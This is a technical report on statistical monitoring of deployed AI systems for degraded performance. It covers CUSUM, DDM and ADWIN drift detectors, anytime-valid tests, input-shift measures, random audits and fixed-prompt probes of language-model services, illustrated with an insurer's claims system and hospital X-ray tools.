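A sample that is large enough overall can be much too small for one group. Home claims make up 30% of the total, so the insurer would need a random sample of about 2,290 claims to include 686 of them. It could use fewer claims by drawing 686 motor and 686 home claims separately, 1,372 in all, and weighting the results by each group's usual share. Every further group adds another 686 if the insurer wants to detect a 5-point fall in each. A group needs far fewer cases if only a large fall would matter. When accuracy on water leaks dropped from 90% to 10%, a few dozen claims were enough to detect it.

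Rare failures are harder to track. If a wave of 300 cases contains no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A wave needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a failure that affects one case in a thousand. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, a team needs about 2,300 cases in each wave.

The batches in the interviewing study were too small to reliably detect the rise in critical failures from 2.8% to 6.3%. An 80% chance of detecting it between two batches would require about 560 recordings in each, but the largest batch had 335. Zhang and Esposito could detect the rise only by combining information from neighbouring batches. For rare and serious failures, a team should also search all its logs for signs that software can detect, such as lost sessions, and write test cases designed to provoke the failure.

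An inexpensive model judge can screen more cases than people can, but it makes detection less reliable. In Li's simulation of a mild fall in quality on one topic, the monitor missed the fall in 2% of runs when an expensive judge scored every output. Having that judge score only a fifth of outputs cut the total cost to about a third, but the monitor then missed the fall in half of the runs. Li also tested a cheap judge that triggered the expensive one when it detected signs of trouble. This cost 28% as much as full scoring and missed the fall in 53% of runs. None of the three setups raised a false alarm. Li describes the fall as intrinsically hard to detect, so cheap screening may work better for larger ones. It can run between full waves but should not replace them.

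### Endurance runs for agents

Short, separate test cases can't reveal faults like the one in Claude Code's memory. In an endurance run, one agent works without a restart while the tester tracks its performance. The duration of this test is the length of that single run, not the number of months the testing schedule covers.

A test run should last at least as long as the longest stretch of real use, including its pauses. Richard and colleagues describe a military system that maintains a picture of the situation from one watch to the next. It passes on its inferences along with its observations, without marking which is which. A run that ended with the first watch would miss any errors that the second watch inherits. If the insurer's claims agent keeps its notes from week to week, a run should last at least two weeks, including the nights and weekends when the agent is idle.

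At planned checkpoints, the tester copies the agent and its memory, gives the copy a fixed set of test claims, and then deletes the copy. Testing the original would add the test claims to its notes and change the rest of the run. The tester should also check the notes against the facts, since an agent may still act correctly when its notes are already out of date. Checkpoints before and after each long pause would show whether the pause itself does damage.

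A second group of agents does the same work but has its memory reset to its starting state every night. If the first group declines and the second does not, the accumulated history is probably the cause, and regular resets may help. Resets also delete useful notes, so the insurer has to compare the accuracy of both groups over the whole period. The tester should check that a reset works, because Richard and colleagues warn that retained information can keep affecting an agent even after attempts to correct it.

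One run is not enough, since an agent's success can vary greatly when it repeats the same task. Richard and colleagues recommend repeating runs with the same model version, configuration, tools and starting memory. They cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents. For seven of the designs, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

Scoring each step reduces the number of runs needed. The agent described earlier has an error rate of 1% in the first 50 steps and 3% in the last 50. If the tester corrects each error so that the run can continue, detecting this difference takes about 770 steps from each half, or 16 runs. This assumes that errors are independent. If one wrong note causes five later errors, those errors together count as little more than one piece of evidence, and the tester needs more runs.

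Once the agent is in service, a team can continue the comparison with what Richard and colleagues call a frozen reference twin, a copy of the agent as the organisation approved it, with the same model, configuration and starting memory. At regular intervals, the team gives the twin a sample of the live agent's inputs and compares the results. A growing difference suggests that the live agent's memory has changed its behaviour, though the change may be an improvement if the agent has learned something useful. If the insurer rents the model, the team can run the twin only while the provider keeps the original version available.

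## Which statistical methods detect a change, and how often do they raise false alarms?

A wave of the right size has a 5% risk of a false alarm in a single comparison, but the risk grows with repeated testing. If the insurer runs a test every month for a year in which nothing changes, each time with new claims and against a large baseline, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

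Other methods limit the risk of false alarms while testing continues. All the methods described here need scored cases, such as the 50 claims that staff check each day. Detecting a change without correct answers requires different methods.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

The insurer could make each test stricter by dividing the 5% risk of a false alarm by twelve, which brings the risk for the whole year back to about 5%. But a wave of 316 claims would then have only a 53% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, instead of an 80% chance. To restore the 80% chance, each wave would need about 539 claims.

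Rerunning a test as data accumulate causes the same problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated data with a constant true rate of 60% and computed an ordinary lower confidence limit that should be wrong 10% of the time. The limit met that error rate when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they checked it repeatedly as data accumulated, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

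If testing never ends, most methods will eventually raise a false alarm, so engineers judge them by two averages. The average run length is the average number of cases until a false alarm. The average detection delay is the average number of cases between a real change and the alarm. A more sensitive alarm limit shortens both.

### The Shewhart chart

The simplest control chart, named after the engineer Walter Shewhart, compares each batch with a fixed limit. For an error rate, the usual upper limit is

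limit = a + 3 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

where a is the baseline error rate and n is the number of cases in the batch. With a baseline of 10% and 50 checked claims a day, the limit is 22.7%, so 12 or more errors in one day trigger an alarm.

If nothing has changed, the chart raises a false alarm about once in 311 days. If the error rate rises to 15%, the chart takes 16 days on average to detect the change. If it jumps to 30%, detection takes little more than one day.

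The calculation assumes that the baseline rate is correct and that errors occur independently. The chart's main weakness is that it treats each day separately. Ten days in a row with eight errors each would be strong evidence of a problem, but none of those days would trigger an alarm.

### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published a method in 1954 that adds up small pieces of evidence. It is known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each case, the insurer updates a running sum:

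S = max(0, previous S + w)

The weight w depends on whether the system was right:

- For an error, w = ln(b/a).
- For a correct case, w = ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

Here a is again the baseline error rate, b is the higher rate that the insurer wants to detect, and ln is the natural logarithm. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h. S never falls below zero, so a long period with few errors can't hide a later decline.

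With a = 10% and b = 15%, an error adds 0.405 to the sum and a correct case subtracts 0.057, so about seven correct cases offset one error. At an error rate of 10%, the sum falls by an average of 0.0109 per case, so it keeps returning to zero. At 15%, it rises by an average of 0.0122 per case.

An approximation by the statistician Abraham Wald gives both averages:

average delay = (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ)/0.01224

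average run length = (eʰ − h − 1)/0.0109

| Threshold h | Average delay after a rise to 15% | Average run length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 247 cases, or 4.9 days | 4,550 cases, or 91 days |
| 5 | 327 cases, or 6.5 days | 13,070 cases, or 261 days |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 adds only 80 cases to the detection delay but almost triples the time between false alarms. The true figures are somewhat higher because the approximation assumes the sum lands exactly on the threshold, when it usually overshoots. At a similar false-alarm rate, CUSUM still detects this change in about a week, compared with 16 days for the Shewhart chart.

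CUSUM also works for changes other than the one it is tuned for. With a threshold of 5, it would take about 230 cases, or less than five days, to detect the new water-leak terms, which raise the error rate to 16.4%. It would take about 1,400 cases, or 28 days, to detect a rise to only 12%. If accuracy fell by half a point a month, CUSUM would probably trigger an alarm within four months, well before accuracy reached 85%. The last time the sum was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began.

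The false-alarm rate depends heavily on how accurately the baseline is measured. If the true baseline error rate is 11% but the insurer has measured it as 10%, false alarms come every 3,600 cases instead of every 13,070. A baseline measured on 686 claims has a standard error of 1.1 points, so being off by one point is quite likely. This is another reason to spend extra scoring effort on the baseline.

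CUSUM also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose claims came in pairs from the same accident and the system always got both right or both wrong. With the threshold still at 5, CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every 1,600 cases, or 32 days. Claims after a storm could be related in a similar way.

A sum tuned to detect an increase in errors won't detect a decrease. It also treats all errors alike, so the insurer needs a separate sum for the costly ones.

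### Detectors that set their own baseline

Two widely used detectors don't require the user to supply a baseline.

**DDM.** João Gama and colleagues published the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, in 2004. It works as follows:

1. After each case i, calculate p, the share of errors among all cases so far, and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. Remember the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest. Call them p_min and s_min.
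3. Issue a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min.
4. Declare drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3 × s_min, and start again.

*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) uses these two levels and starts checking after 30 cases. *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations* (2025) points out that DDM assumes the error rate will fall or stay constant as a model learns.

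DDM takes longer to detect a change the longer a system has been running, because p is an average over the whole history. If the insurer's error rate rises from 10% to 15% after 2,000 cases, p + s reaches the drift level after about 790 more cases. If the same rise comes after 10,000 cases, it takes about 1,400.

A run of error-free cases at the start can cause a false alarm. At an error rate of 10%, about 4% of systems make no error in their first 30 cases. The stored minimum error rate is then zero, so the next error triggers an alarm.

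**ADWIN.** Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced a method that keeps a window of recent cases and adjusts its length. It considers splits of the window into an older and a newer part, and compares their average error rates. When the averages differ by more than a limit, ADWIN drops the older cases and reports a change. In its simplest form, the limit is

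limit = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

If the true average is constant, the chance that ADWIN wrongly shortens its window of cases at any one step is at most δ, the accepted risk of a false alarm.

That guarantee covers only one step, so with δ at the common setting of 0.002, it would allow a false alarm every 500 cases, or ten days. Actual false alarms are much rarer because the limit is conservative, but this also delays detection. With 10,000 older cases, the insurer would need about 5,300 newer ones before a 5-point difference exceeded the limit. A tighter limit that accounts for how much the errors vary needs about 2,000. CUSUM needs only 327 because the insurer has already specified the baseline and the size of the change.

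ADWIN is most useful when nobody knows the normal error rate or what kind of change to expect. It assumes that cases are independent, and it detects improvements as well as declines. After detecting a decline, it drops the older cases and compares new results only with the worse performance. Several small declines could each trigger an alarm without any alarm showing the total decline, so the insurer should also keep comparing results with the baseline from release.

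### Tests that may be checked after every case

An anytime-valid test, which is based on an idea from betting, limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often someone checks the result.

Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the system's error rate is still 10% or less. Each error multiplies the gambler's money by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, and each correct case multiplies it by 0.85/0.90 = 0.944. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is

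0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1

The game is then fair, or a losing one if the error rate is lower, so large winnings are evidence that the error rate has risen. This running amount is a simple example of an e-process. By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the chance that the amount ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c. An insurer that raises an alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even if it checks after every case for ten years.

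The logarithm of the gambler's money is the CUSUM sum without the reset at zero, and the lack of a reset can delay detection. If the error rate is 15% from the start, the money reaches $20 after about 245 cases. But after 1,000 cases at the normal rate, the gambler typically has about $0.00002, and a rise to 15% at that point would take about 1,135 cases, or 23 days, to detect.

A team can avoid this by starting a new bet at every case and raising an alarm when any of them succeeds. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a proof by Gary Lorden that the average run length is then at least 1/δ, where δ is the risk allowed for each bet. CUSUM effectively does this. A threshold of 5 corresponds to winnings of e⁵, or $148, so the guaranteed average run length is only 148 cases, while Wald's approximation gives 13,070. The guarantee doesn't depend on the approximation, but it is far too conservative for choosing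 a threshold.

#### Testing for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that ignores harmless changes. It raises an alarm when

lower limit for the live error rate > upper limit for the baseline error rate + tolerance

The lower limit is valid at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. The same test works for other measures of loss with a known maximum.

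In one experiment with a tolerance of 10 points, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was given images with distortions such as blurring, zigzag lines and shifted digits. Only the shifted digits consistently triggered an alarm, although people would probably find them the easiest to read.

The test can miss moderate harm if the baseline has few cases. In the simulation, 1,000 baseline cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points. If the insurer had the same uncertainty and a tolerance of 5 points, the test would need evidence of an error rate above 17.5% to raise an alarm. The new water-leak terms raise the rate to 16.4%, so the test would probably never detect the increase.

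The insurer could instead test whether the error rate is above 15%, its limit for harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for such a fixed limit. But even with the best possible bets, it would take about 4,000 cases, or 80 days, to show that a rate of 16.4% is above 15%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the delay is longer when the rise in loss is smaller. CUSUM detects the same event within five days because it tests only whether the error rate has risen from 10%, which is easier to establish. A CUSUM alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate, and the slower test can support a claim that the error rate is above the agreed limit.

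When the error rate keeps changing, the version of the test that remains valid tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so earlier good results can hide a recent decline in performance. If the error rate is 10% for the first 10,000 cases and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 15%.

#### Weighted conformal martingales

A bettor can also bet on how unusual each new case looks. Suppose an insurer uses a model to estimate repair costs and has the errors of 99 past estimates. If only five of those errors are larger than the error on a new claim, that claim's conformal p-value is between 0.05 and 0.06. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A series of low p-values suggests that the model is making unusually large errors.

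The bettor might multiply the money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.05 gives a factor of 1.45 and a p-value of 0.90 gives 0.60. The factor averages 1 over all p-values. The running amount is called a conformal martingale, and Ville's inequality also applies to it.

An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm about a harmless change in the mix of cases. To address this, *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current ones. It also uses a second martingale that monitors only the inputs. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, *WATCH* diagnoses concept drift. If both do, it diagnoses a change in inputs too large for reweighting to correct.

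With the chance of ever raising a false alarm set at 1%, the weighted method took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect a harmful change in datasets on medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537, 603 and 803. When both approaches allowed a false alarm every 20,000 cases on average, the gap almost disappeared on two of the datasets. Ordinary martingales detected harmful changes about as quickly as the weighted method, but the weights helped avoid unnecessary alarms when the mix of cases changed harmlessly.

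The guarantee depends on correctly estimating how the mix has changed. It also requires that the order of earlier cases not affect a new case, though which cases came before can. Prinster and colleagues added this second condition to a later version of their paper after finding a counterexample. They say the condition holds in the setting they tested, so the experiments are unaffected.

### How the detectors compare

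A detector's record depends strongly on the model it watches. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, applied the same detectors to three models on the same artificial data, which contained gradual changes:

| Model | Detector | Cases between false alarms | Average delay in cases | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
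| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 30% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |

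DDM went about 170 times longer between false alarms with naive Bayes, a simple probability model, than with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. The delays count only the changes that a detector found, so DDM's short delay in the last row excludes the 80% of changes it missed.

Iovine and colleagues ran ten detectors on 16 data streams, using a simple model of their own design to make the comparison fairer. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while DDM raised few false alarms but was slow. The researchers used default settings throughout, which probably put some methods at a disadvantage.

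Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, reached a very different verdict on DDM. He simulated streams of 20,000 cases, with a change halfway through in three of the four kinds of stream. At default settings, DDM raised an alarm in 80% of the streams in which nothing changed. The results over all the streams were:

| Detector | Runs with a false alarm | Changes missed | Delay in cases, when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
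| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of those on the hardest stream | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| Weighted martingales, rebuilt by Oda | 20% | 60% of those on the hardest stream | 34–5,506 |
| Oda's own method | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

The Page-Hinkley test, which *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes as a form of CUSUM, measures deviations from a running average instead of a fixed baseline. It did well in the table, but when Oda adjusted it to raise no false alarms on unchanged data, it missed every change on the hardest stream. He found no DDM setting that avoided false alarms.

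Oda's method compares recent data with a reference window and looks separately for changes in the inputs and in the correct answers. It raised no false alarms in 40 runs, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. Oda also designed the test. The results for weighted martingales come from his reconstruction of that method, which detected large changes much faster than his own method did.

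He also measured how much anytime validity slows testing. In one comparison, an anytime-valid version of his method took 20% longer than invalid repeated testing. In another, which included borderline changes, it took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long on the clear cases. On the borderline cases, repeated testing reached a firm decision in 63% of runs, but those decisions were split almost evenly between two opposite diagnoses.

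Detectors perform worse on more realistic data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets with artificially inserted changes. The researchers tuned each detector on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. One change gave all cases of one class a different correct label. When this change happened gradually, the best detectors were SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with earlier ones. Their precision was only 0.23, so about three in four of their alarms were false.

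Another detector, GMA, caught nearly every change in the benchmark, but more than 90% of its alarms were false. A high detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. On one dataset, CUSUM's combined score for precision and detection ranged from 0 to 0.60 depending on the model it monitored.

These figures don't transfer directly to the insurer. The models in all three comparisons kept learning from new cases, so their error rates could recover before a detector had enough data to detect the change. The insurer's model stays fixed between releases, so its error rate stays high after a lasting change, which makes the change easier to detect. But the seven-dataset benchmark used shuffled data, which removed seasonal patterns and clusters of related cases. The insurer's claims contain both, which could cause additional false alarms.

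### Setting the alarm

The insurer can measure its own false-alarm rate by simulation:

1. Take scored claims from a period in which the system worked normally.
2. Draw whole days at random from that period to build many artificial years. Drawing whole days keeps claims from the same storm day together.
3. Run the detector on each artificial year and count the alarms, all of which are false.
4. Adjust the threshold until the number of alarms is one that staff can investigate.
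5. Change some correct results to errors from a chosen day onwards, and measure how long the detector takes to raise an alarm.

If a storm lasts a week, the blocks must be at least a week long. The simulation can't include seasons missing from the original data, so the insurer should rerun it after collecting a full year of data.

A Shewhart chart and a CUSUM work well together because the chart is easy to read after a sudden failure and the CUSUM detects smaller declines. Running both would increase false alarms, to at most about one every 142 days on average with the settings above. A separate CUSUM for each kind of claim would add more false alarms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends methods that control false alarms jointly when a hospital monitors many measures and patient groups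 at once.

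## What can be detected when correct answers are late or missing?

All the detectors in the previous section need scored cases. The insurer learns a claim's true outcome after 60 days, so accuracy measured against true outcomes describes the system as it was two months ago. At any moment, about 60,000 recent claims have no known outcome, and staff have checked only 3,000 of them by hand. Some outcomes can never be known, such as whether an applicant a lender turned down would have repaid.

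Teams therefore look at the inputs, the outputs, the system's confidence and users' reactions, which are all available the same day. Two earlier events show how much teams can detect from these substitutes. Suppose the system is right on 93% of motor claims and 83% of home claims. When the share of home claims doubles to 60% in the storm season, accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. Under the new policy terms on water leaks, the mix of claims stays the same, but accuracy falls to 83.6%.

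### Comparing inputs

The population stability index (PSI) compares how cases divide into groups now and in the baseline period:

PSI = sum over groups of (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share/baseline share)

For the storm season, the calculation is:

| Kind of claim | Baseline share | Current share | Difference | ln(current/baseline) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 | −0.560 | 0.168 |
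| Home | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.693 | 0.208 |

The PSI is 0.376. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change. The rule does not adjust for sample size. If nothing has changed and the baseline is large, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (number of groups − 1)/n, where n is the number of current cases. With ten groups, that is 0.009 for 1,000 claims but 0.18 for 50.

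For a number such as a repair estimate, a team can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

Z = largest value over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

F(z) is the share of claims with an estimate of z or less. Suppose F($2,000) falls from 0.50 to 0.40 after a garage network starts including tax in its estimates, a gap of 0.10. With 1,000 claims in each period, chance alone produces a largest gap between the two periods' F(z) above 0.061 only 5% of the time, so one day's claims are enough to detect the change.

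Testing many features separately increases the risk of a false alarm. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted overall risk by the number of tests. If the accepted risk is 5% and there are 40 features, each test may have a false-alarm risk of 0.125%.

Separate tests also miss changes in how features combine. If most large claims used to be motor claims and are now home claims, the distribution of amounts and the mix of kinds could both look the same as before. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records instead:

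MMD² = average similarity of two old claims + average similarity of two new claims − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new claim

Similarity is measured by a function called a kernel, which typically gives 1 for identical claims and falls towards 0 as they become more different. If the periods don't differ, an old and a new claim are as similar as two old ones, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large a result chance could produce, the tester shuffles the old and new claims together many times and recalculates. The method is slow with many claims because it compares every pair, and it becomes less able to detect differences as the number of features grows.

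Rabanser and colleagues compared several such tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. They added noise, removed images of one class or made other changes, affecting 10% to 100% of the images. They then ran the tests on samples of 10 to 10,000 images. Running the images through an already trained classifier and comparing its outputs worked best. This reduces the 784 pixels of a digit to ten probabilities, which are much easier to compare. But very different images can produce the same output, so some shifts could go unnoticed.

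#### Small changes and large samples

Real inputs always differ at least slightly between two periods, and with enough cases even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Suppose the share of motor claims falls from 70% to 69% between two 90-day periods with 90,000 claims each. The difference is 4.6 standard errors, far more than chance would explain, yet accuracy falls by only 0.1 points and the PSI is only 0.0005. A team should therefore report the size of the change as well as the p-value, and set the alarm limit by size.

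Large shifts can also be harmless. Kore and colleagues found that COVID-19 changed a hospital group's chest X-rays but left the classifier's average performance roughly level. The insurer's PSI would still be 0.376 if its system were equally accurate on both kinds of claim and the storm did no harm.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check for harm when few correct answers are available. A team trains a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If this classifier does better than chance on cases it was not trained on, the inputs have changed. People then label the cases it most confidently identifies as new and compare those labels with the original model's answers. In the storm season, the second classifier would mostly pick out home claims, and staff would find that the system sorts 83% of them correctly. That is a useful warning about home claims, but it understates the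 system's overall accuracy of 87%.

#### Why concept drift can be invisible

Input tests detect only changes in P(X), and the new water-leak terms change only P(Y|X). Any statistic a monitor calculates from the claims and the system's answers therefore has the same distribution as before. The monitor will raise an alarm no more often than on an ordinary day, no matter how many claims it processes or how sophisticated its method is.

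Guan and colleagues note that in practice, concept drift may come with a change in inputs. A new type of fraud, for instance, may involve unusual amounts. An input test can then catch the drift, but only because the inputs also changed.

#### Outliers in two hospital trusts

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a monitoring system that needs no correct answers. The system monitored two commercial tools that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays at two UK National Health Service trusts. Each trust processed its own images and shared only summary results. The team replayed stored X-rays, so the study shows that the system can run in a hospital network but not that it protects patients. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

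To monitor inputs, FAMOS used a model to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers, condensed these to 27, and flagged X-rays far from the average. At the first trust, it flagged 78 of 898. Most of the flagged X-rays had a problem, usually a badly positioned patient. Staff can correct such problems, so the flags are useful for quality control.

However, the number of flags is not evidence of drift, because the team set the threshold from the same X-rays, close to the value that 10% of them would exceed. FAMOS would have flagged a little under 10% whether or not anything had changed, and it flagged 78 of 898 (8.7%). To detect drift, a hospital would have to fix the threshold on baseline images and check whether the share of later images above it rises.

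### Changes in outputs and confidence

A system's outputs are easier to compare than its inputs. Guan and colleagues suggest tracking how often the system gives each answer, how confident it is, how stable its predictions are, and the entropy of its output probabilities. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the possible answers. The insurer could track the share of claims that its system pays immediately. If that share is normally 60%, a fall to 55% one day is a difference of about three standard errors.

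The share of each answer can also change because the mix of cases has changed. Luis and colleagues accounted for this with a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart. They used baseline X-rays to estimate how likely a tool was to report each finding for a patient of a given age and sex. The chart then added up evidence that the odds of the tool reporting a finding had doubled. Each reported finding added 0.60 to the sum if its expected probability was 10%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%, because a more likely finding is less surprising. They used a separate chart to detect whether the odds had halved.

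Most findings were stable. One tool produced three signals and the other produced one, although neither vendor updated its model during the study. The team set each chart's false-alarm risk at about 5% and did not correct for running many charts. A tool with 20 findings and two charts per finding would average two false alarms even if nothing changed, so chance could explain some or all of the four signals. The adjustment covered only age and sex, so a change in how ill the patients were could also look like a change in the tool.

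#### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some models attach to each answer a probability that it is right. If these probabilities are well calibrated, their average estimates accuracy:

estimated accuracy = sum of confidence over all cases ÷ number of cases

Suppose the insurer's system has an average confidence of 93% on motor claims and 83% on home claims, which matches its accuracy on each. In the storm season, its estimated accuracy is 0.4 × 93% + 0.6 × 83% = 87%. This estimate is correct and available the same day. A related method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold that 90% of baseline claims exceed, to match the baseline accuracy of 90%. The share of later claims above that threshold is then the estimate of the new accuracy.

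Both methods assume that P(Y|X) is stable. After the change in policy terms, the system reports the same confidence for water leaks as before, so the estimate stays at 90% while true accuracy is 83.6%. The confidence must also be accurate for each kind of case, not just on average. If the system reported 90% for every claim, it would look perfectly calibrated at release, but the estimate for the storm season would be three percentage points too high.

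Calibration can drift, and in the clinical systems described in *Validation is not enough*, it worsened before the ranking of patients did. An estimate based on confidence may therefore become unreliable before other measures show a problem. Each day, the insurer can check the estimate from two months earlier against the outcomes that have since arrived.

A similar calculation can reveal label shift, a change in the overall share of each correct answer. Dolin and colleagues point to a method called black box shift estimation. Suppose a disease model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. When 10% of patients are sick, it flags 17% of all patients. If it now flags 24%, the share of sick patients is probably (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 20%. The hospital can estimate this without waiting for confirmed diagnoses, provided sick and healthy patients each still look the same as before.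 If a new scanner made the model flag more healthy patients, the hospital would wrongly conclude that more patients were sick.

### User overrides, complaints and early outcomes

When people review a system's answers, the share they reject can be measured immediately. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each trust to accept or reject the tools' results in ten sessions of 18 X-rays each over three months. Agreement at the first trust stayed near 72%. At the second, it rose from about 71% to 83%, according to the team's statistical model.

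Without correct diagnoses, the study can't show whether the rise means that readers had learned when to trust the tool or that they had stopped checking carefully (automation bias). The evidence for a change is also modest, since no individual reader crossed the control limits. Workload may explain the difference between the trusts, because readers at the second were doctors in training who did the work alongside their clinical duties, while those at the first were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside.

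The override rate can therefore fall while accuracy stays the same or gets worse. The insurer can measure how carefully staff check by occasionally giving them claims where the AI's answer is known to be wrong. If staff catch fewer of these errors than before, a lower override rate isn't good evidence that the AI is still accurate.

Complaints have a different weakness, which is that people report only the errors that hurt them. Claimants may complain when their valid claims wait for staff, but not when the system wrongly pays them. The 72 water-leak claims that the system wrongly pays each day under the new terms would therefore not increase complaints. Rising expectations can also increase complaints when a system has not changed, as the votes from Chatbot Arena suggested.

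Early outcomes can be more informative. Dolin and colleagues give the example of hospital readmission within 30 days as a stand-in for readmission within 90. The insurer could count claims that staff reopen within ten days. It should regularly check that this early sign still predicts the final outcome, because the relationship between them can also drift.

A platform can also delete monitoring data before anyone needs them. The FAMOS platform kept raw data for 30 days, and the team collected the second trust's data too late, so it could analyse inputs and outputs at only one trust. Under the same rule, the insurer would delete each claim's input and output a month before learning whether the system had been right. It should keep both until it learns the outcome and staff have finished any investigation.

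### Small random audits

A team can detect every kind of degradation only if it has correct answers, but it doesn't need many. With the CUSUM settings described earlier, detecting the new water-leak terms takes about 230 randomly chosen claims. Even a team that checks only ten claims a day by hand would therefore detect them in about 23 days, while the first true outcomes would arrive after 60 days.

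Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat monitoring as a set of statistical tests with known error rates, and use correct answers sparingly. They ask separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed tolerance, which a single alarm would not distinguish.

Another test checks whether performance still meets a fixed minimum, and it can give a different result from the tolerance test. If accuracy at one branch of the insurer falls from 95% to 89%, the 6-point drop exceeds a tolerance of 5 points, but accuracy is still above the minimum of 85%.

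Another of their tests compares the joint distribution of inputs and errors, so it can detect a decline in one group that an average hides. Suppose a system's accuracy was 90% on both motor and home claims, then rose to 93% on motor claims and fell to 83% on home claims. If 70% of claims are motor claims, as usual, overall accuracy is still 90%, but home claims now account for a larger share of the errors.

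Dolin and colleagues' proposal is a position paper on predictive models in medicine and does not cover generative models. It also places the performance test after a significant change in the data. A team that took this to mean checking answers only after an input alarm would miss the water-leak problem. The paper includes a test for concept drift, but that test also needs correct answers. Teams therefore need to continue some random checks even when no input monitor has raised an alarm.

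Where labels are scarce, Dolin and colleagues suggest checking the most informative cases, such as those where the model is least certain. This can find more errors for the same effort, but it would not favour water-leak claims, because the system is no less certain about them after the rules change. Using knowledge of the business works better here. When the new terms take effect, the insurer could choose 10 of its 50 daily checks from water-leak claims and 40 from the rest. On the first day, staff would expect nine errors among those ten, compared with one before the change.

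Such a sample no longer represents all claims, so the insurer has to weight the results by each group's true share. Water leaks make up 8% of claims, so the weighted estimate is 0.08 × 10% + 0.92 × 90% = 83.6%. Without the weights, it would be 74%.

### Fixed-prompt probes for language-model services

The insurer's letters are harder to monitor because people must read them to score them. But the insurer can check with little effort whether the rented model behind them has changed. It sends the same prompts at intervals and tests whether the outputs still come from the same distribution, which doesn't require anyone to judge their quality.

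Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test based on MMD. The customer needs a reference sample, which can come from the same service at an earlier date or, for an openly available model, from a copy on the customer's own computers. The test then works as follows:

1. Send each of about 25 prompts ten times and store the answers.
2. Send the same prompts again later, with the same settings.
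3. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same word fragment or character. This count is the kernel.
4. Compare the similarity within each sample with the similarity between the samples.
5. Shuffle the old and new answers many times to see how large a difference chance would produce.

Suppose two old answers match at 40% of positions on average, two new ones also match at 40%, and an old and a new one match at 30%. The MMD is then 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.20.

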